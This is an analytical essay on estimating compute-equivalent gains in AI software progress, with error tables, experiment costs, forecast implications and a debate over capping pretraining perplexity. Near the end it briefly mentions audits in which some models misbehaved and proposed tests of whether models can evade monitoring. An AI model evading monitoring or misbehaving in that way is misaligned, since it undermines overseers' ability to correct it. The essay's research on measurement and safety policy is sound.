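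Byrnes also suspects double counting in some companies' figures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that better algorithms and more efficient use of hardware together gave about a 4-fold gain per year. Suppose a company buys more chips, and slower communication between them reduces their usable speed from 60% of peak to 40%. If engineers restore it to 60%, the company might record a 1.5-fold software gain. An outsider who already assumes that the extra chips run at 60% of peak would then count the same improvement twice. Byrnes is guessing about how Amodei arrived at his figure, but anyone who multiplies a company's efficiency gains by its growth in compute risks this error.

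As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests that this roughly 600-fold saving could come from cheaper hardware (6-fold), better use of the hardware (2.5-fold), learning algorithms (5-fold) and better data (8-fold). Only the algorithms and data reduce training compute, so software progress would be 40-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year. Byrnes guessed the breakdown to fit the total, and GPT-2 is an easy target, which tends to make the rate look low.

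Other commenters thought Byrnes's estimate left out too much. One listed newer methods that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, such as more elaborate mixture-of-experts designs and the Muon optimizer. One of the study's researchers replied that it covered only the period up to 2023. Another commenter argued that reasoning training should also count as an efficiency gain, since it lets a smaller model match a larger one that lacks it. Byrnes accepts that such methods matter but puts them in a separate category.

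Qwen3 performs vastly better than Llama 2 despite having nearly the same architecture and training setup. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's larger dataset, which is much closer to the tasks people test and includes synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages and may still be better at answering questions about obscure internet forums, which benchmarks don't cover. Millidge proposed training old and new designs on both old and new data to separate the effects of design and data. Patel and Han did roughly this with small models and found that data produced a larger gain than design.

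Better data can't explain every estimate equally well. The 2024 rate of about 3 comes from loss on fixed sets of text. Synthetic mathematics problems should hardly affect that loss, so Byrnes's argument about scale is the more relevant objection there. Millidge's argument applies mainly to the higher rates from benchmark scores, and it doesn't make those rates wrong, because software progress includes better data by definition. Gains from data count in full when estimating how soon a smaller company could match today's models on the same tasks, but they are less informative about tasks for which no one has collected data.

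## Correcting a published figure and designing a better test

Most readers of a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) can't rerun the experiment, but they can often judge whether the figure is too high or too low. The table gives the direction of each error and how to recognize it in a paper.

| Error | Effect on the CEG | How it shows in a paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting the best of several tests | too high | "up to", or one test in the summary and the rest in an appendix |
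| Under-tuned baseline | too high | baseline settings copied from earlier work |
| Separate gains multiplied together | usually too high | no run with all the methods at once |
| Teacher, data or inference compute left out | too high as a measure of total savings | no count of tokens per answer, or a student model with no teacher in the accounts |
| Flat baseline curve | too high, or meaningless | plain models of very different sizes with similar scores |
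| Matched pair read as an exact value | too low | "outperforms a model 20 times larger" |
| Under-tuned new method | too low | the new method runs with the baseline's settings |
| Saturated test | too low, or unknown | both scores near the maximum |
| Baseline models from different years | too low | a scaling curve drawn through successive releases |
| Training aimed at the test | too high, or too low if the baseline had it | models of different ages and no fresh questions |
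| Poor balance of model size and data | too high if the larger plain model is worse balanced, too low if the smaller one is | tokens per parameter vary along the curve |
| Gain measured at another scale | either | results at only one model size |
| Extrapolation beyond the plain models | either | an improved score higher than any plain model's |

### A worked correction

Suppose a paper tests a method on five benchmarks and reports that, on the benchmark where the method does best, a model using it beats a plain model trained with 20 times the compute. The results on the other four benchmarks can't be converted into compute equivalents. The assumptions in this correction are only illustrative.

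| Step | Assumption | Factor | CEG after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figure | best of five tests | | 20 |
| Selection | independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log₁₀ scale | ÷ 2.2 | 9 |
| Baseline tuning | the plain models wasted a third of their compute | ÷ 1.5 | 6 |
| Lower bound | the next plain model, with 80 times the compute, still won | × 2 | 12 |

The first factor is the expected inflation of the highest of five estimates. The last is a midpoint. The method beat a plain model at 20 times the compute and lost to one at 80 times, so the gain before the other corrections was between 20 and 80, and the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 40. If the paper had included no larger plain model that outperformed the method, the upward correction would have no limit, and the right entry would be "above 6".

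If the 0.3 includes real differences between the tests, the corrected figure applies to a typical test among the five, and the gain on the best one is higher. An analyst who can convert all five results should take the geometric mean of the converted values instead of selecting one.

A single corrected number would overstate the precision. On the log₁₀ scale, the highest of five such estimates still has a standard deviation of about 0.2. If the baseline's tuning and the position between the two plain models contribute standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.17, and all three errors are independent, the combined standard deviation is 0.28. This gives an 80% range of about 5 to 28 around the central figure of 12.

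### Errors with a common cause

The errors are rarely independent. Suppose the developers trained their largest plain model badly. That model would score too low on all five tests, flatten the baseline curve and be easier to beat in a matched pair. An analyst who treated these as three separate errors and divided the CEG by 2 for each would cut it by a factor of 8, when retraining that one model might have cut it by a factor of only 2.

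Shared errors make the selection correction in the worked example smaller, because an error common to all five tests can't make one of them stand out. If half of the variance is shared, the selection factor is about 1.8 instead of 2.2, and the final figure is 15 instead of 12. Shared errors also widen the 80% range around 12, from 5–28 to about 4–38 if the correlation between the three remaining errors is 0.5.

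The safest procedure is to trace the effect of each cause of error through the whole calculation. Where possible, the analyst should correct the scores, for example by preparing all models equally for a test, and then refit the curve, because a refit counts each cause once. A report could then give the result as "about 12, with an 80% range of 4 to 38, on five mathematics tests, for models of about 10²² FLOP, at ten times the usual inference compute".

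### A direct test

Davidson and colleagues wanted later researchers to replace their estimates with controlled experiments that compare one model family with and without the method, using compute-optimal training and benchmarks chosen in advance. They also asked for more benchmarks and model sizes per method, so that researchers could fit one scaling curve with the method and another without it. The following design adds safeguards against the other errors in the table.

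1. Before training anything, publish the list of tests, the weight of each subject, the formula for the average and the rule for dropping a saturated test.
2. Train the plain and improved versions at four compute levels, for example 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, these models have about 0.3 to 9 billion parameters.
3. Give both versions the same number of tuning runs over the same settings, and repeat the best setting with several random seeds.
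4. Score every model on questions written after the training data ends, following equal practice with the test format.
5. For several methods, run a partial factorial design at the smaller sizes, and compare the version with all the methods to the one with none at the largest.
6. Publish every result, along with the compute for tuning, data generation, fine-tuning and answers.

The practice in step 4 matters especially for small models, because without it they may score no better than chance on tests such as MMLU, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found for older models.

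The number of questions can limit precision more than the number of runs does. With 1,000 questions, one standard error on a score of 50% is 1.6 points. If plain models gain 10 points from each tenfold increase in compute, that error corresponds to a factor of about 1.4 in the CEG. Averaging ten such tests reduces the factor to about 1.1. Repeated runs by Zhao and colleagues suggest that, with three seeds per version, random variation between runs gives an error of about 11%. Three seeds are enough to distinguish a CEG of 1.5 from no gain, but a CEG of 1.1 would take about 15 runs of each version.

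*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) argues more broadly for experiments. Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can about software progress from existing data. Researchers who study released models can't control which algorithms and data each developer used, and Whitfill's analysis of selection bias shows how much that can matter. Ho and Whitfill suggest measuring how much progress comes from data, as Patel and Han later did with small models, and testing whether methods that work in small runs also work in large ones. They also propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and counting the improvements each group finds, to measure how much compute it takes to discover a method.

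Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle everything, since researchers could still interpret the results with a bad model. A reader of their article suspected that ordinary machine-learning research had already collected such data, but this seems unlikely given how few papers measure a joint CEG. The reader also preferred to study what stops AI from doing real research tasks, which is fair because even a perfect CEG doesn't establish that a model can do a particular job.

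### What the test would cost

An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. At 35% of that speed and an assumed rent of $2 an hour, 10²² FLOP costs about $16,000. The estimates below assume 15 runs per version at each of the three smaller sizes and three at the largest.

| Test | Training compute, in FLOP | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| One method, up to 10²² FLOP per run | 9 × 10²² | $150,000 |
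| Ten methods in 32 combinations, with only two versions at the largest size | 6 × 10²³ | $940,000 |
| One method, a single pair of runs at 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁶ | $320 million |

These figures exclude salaries and the cost of new test questions. A university group with a good grant could afford the first test, and a research institute or government could afford the second. Only a few companies could run the third. Ho and Whitfill name this as the main practical obstacle, because testing a method at the frontier takes as much compute as a frontier training run.

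Prompts, tools and other post-training enhancements take less compute to test, because researchers can apply them to an existing open model family. However, developers usually train the small models in such families on far more text than is compute-optimal.

A company could also add the test to the small training runs it already needs to plan a large model. Outsiders would then need a way to check the result. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Those evaluators could confirm that the company set the tests in advance and reported every run.

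### Forecasts

Errors in a CEG affect forecasts through the yearly growth rates used to make them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) multiplies three such rates: 4.5 for training compute, 3 for more efficient training and 3 for post-training enhancements. The last is an informal estimate from Anthropic's scaling policy, which sets rules for matching safeguards to more capable models. The product is about 40, which the paper reports as more than 30-fold a year.

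That multiplication assumes the gains don't overlap. If the post-training factor were 1.5 instead of 3, the product would be about 20, and a millionfold increase would take 4.6 years instead of 3.7. An error of this size shifts a date by months, which is tolerable for many purposes.

The 2023 survey can't supply a better rate for post-training. Nearly all the methods it covers date from 2022 and 2023, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes. Turning them into a trend also requires guessing how methods combine and what counts as an average task.

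Overestimating the growth rate of effective compute can also make a forecast more modest. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 powers of ten once AI can automate AI research. It counts this as 6 to 16 years of progress, because effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. If the growth had been fivefold a year, the same gains would equal 9 to 23 years of progress, and if it had been 30-fold, only 4 to 11.

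Some forecasts depend on whether the returns to AI research exceed 1, the value above which software progress could feed on itself and accelerate. Ho and Whitfill estimate these returns by dividing the yearly growth of software efficiency, 1.1 in natural logarithms or about threefold, by the growth of research inputs. With two thirds of the weight on compute and one third on staff, input growth is about 1.15, so the returns are about 0.95. Twofold yearly software growth would give 0.6, and sixfold growth would give 1.6. Published estimates of software growth therefore imply returns on both sides of 1.

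But if automated researchers can't get more compute for experiments, Ho and Whitfill's simplest correction cuts the returns to a third. The software rate would then have to exceed about 30-fold a year to pass the threshold. Knowing how far compute limits research would improve this forecast more than a more precise CEG would.

### Safety margins

Davidson and colleagues recommend testing models for dangerous abilities with the best available enhancements and still treating the result as a lower bound. They cite Anthropic's early practice, in which a model passed a dangerous task if it succeeded 10% of the time. The model reached a warning threshold if it passed half the tasks.

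If post-training multiplies effective compute by a constant factor each year, the necessary margin depends heavily on how long the model stays in use without a new test.

| Yearly gain from post-training | Margin for three months | Margin for two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.2 | 4 |
| 3-fold | 1.3 | 9 |
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 100 |

Anthropic's 2023 policy required new tests every three months, or sooner if effective compute had grown fourfold. On that schedule, the informal threefold estimate could be badly wrong without much harm. The error matters far more for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot retest or withdraw each modified copy. For such a model, understating the gain does more harm than overstating it, so the margin should be based on the top of the range, 38 in the worked example, rather than the central value, 12.

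A company deciding whether a method can replace a larger training run has the opposite problem, because overstating the CEG leaves it with a weaker model than it planned. It should therefore check that the method is still worthwhile at a CEG of 4. Overstatement also matters in safety policy when it delays a harmless and useful model, but the developer can still release that model later.

Laws that count only raw compute avoid these estimates but can miss capable models. 机器之心 reports that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP, and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less compute than that. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* raises the related concern that different kinds of training yield different amounts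 of capability for the same compute.

Setting the law's threshold in effective compute would not solve the problem. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a method with a CEG of 4 to 38 has an effective compute between 8 × 10²⁵ and 7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so it could fall on either side of the threshold. A lower threshold on raw compute would cover the model without a dispute over the method's CEG.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

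In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using perplexity to compare developers and pace AI development (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Perplexity expresses the same information as validation loss and needs no conversion into compute. Companies would agree on perplexity limits and not cross one until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

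Kaplan replied for Anthropic in December with the company's own loss figures and three objections to basing a limit on loss. The first is that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. 机器之心 reports the figures from the reply, with capability measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's test set | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
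| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

The CEG of moving from GPT-4o to o3 is close to 1 when measured by loss, but much higher when measured by the index. The 2025 study of the Epoch index scored some of the same models on its original scale, and comparing the two sets of scores suggests that one unit on that scale equals 30 to 42 points on the scale used here. With the average slope from the Llama models, o3's 22-point lead is worth roughly 20 to 70 times the training compute. This conversion is crude, and the gain includes the benefit of longer answers, but no plausible slope would bring the estimate near 1.

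Pretraining can also improve without an equal change in the index. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. The capability index did not speed up nearly as much. By contrast, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, although almost three years separate them. A conversion rate between loss and capability estimated in one of these periods would fail in the other.

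Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. It fits the Epoch index to loss and release date for 19 open reasoning models. At constant loss, the index rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models, so a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. By the same crude conversion, 6.9 points is a gain of about 3- to 4-fold a year. That is close to Anthropic's informal threefold estimate, but it is weak support because some of these models probably learned from stronger ones and they also write longer answers. Ivanov doubts that the result would apply to closed models, especially if a cap pushed companies to put more effort into post-training.

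Kaplan's second objection is that companies could make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing the end of the learning-rate schedule. The third is that a cap would push companies to do more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Anthropic considers harder to align. In its audits of four models from the same generation, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less, though Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

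Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, accept much of this criticism but still favor a cap. They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which in their view makes the cap incomplete but not harmful. They also think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. They worry more that companies would stockpile better algorithms during the pause and improve very quickly once it ended.

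Which error is worse depends on what else restrains the companies. If a cap on loss is the only limit, understating post-training gains is worse, because capabilities would keep rising while the agreed measure did not change. If the alternative to the cap is no limit, overstating those gains could lead governments to reject a cap that would have slowed progress considerably.
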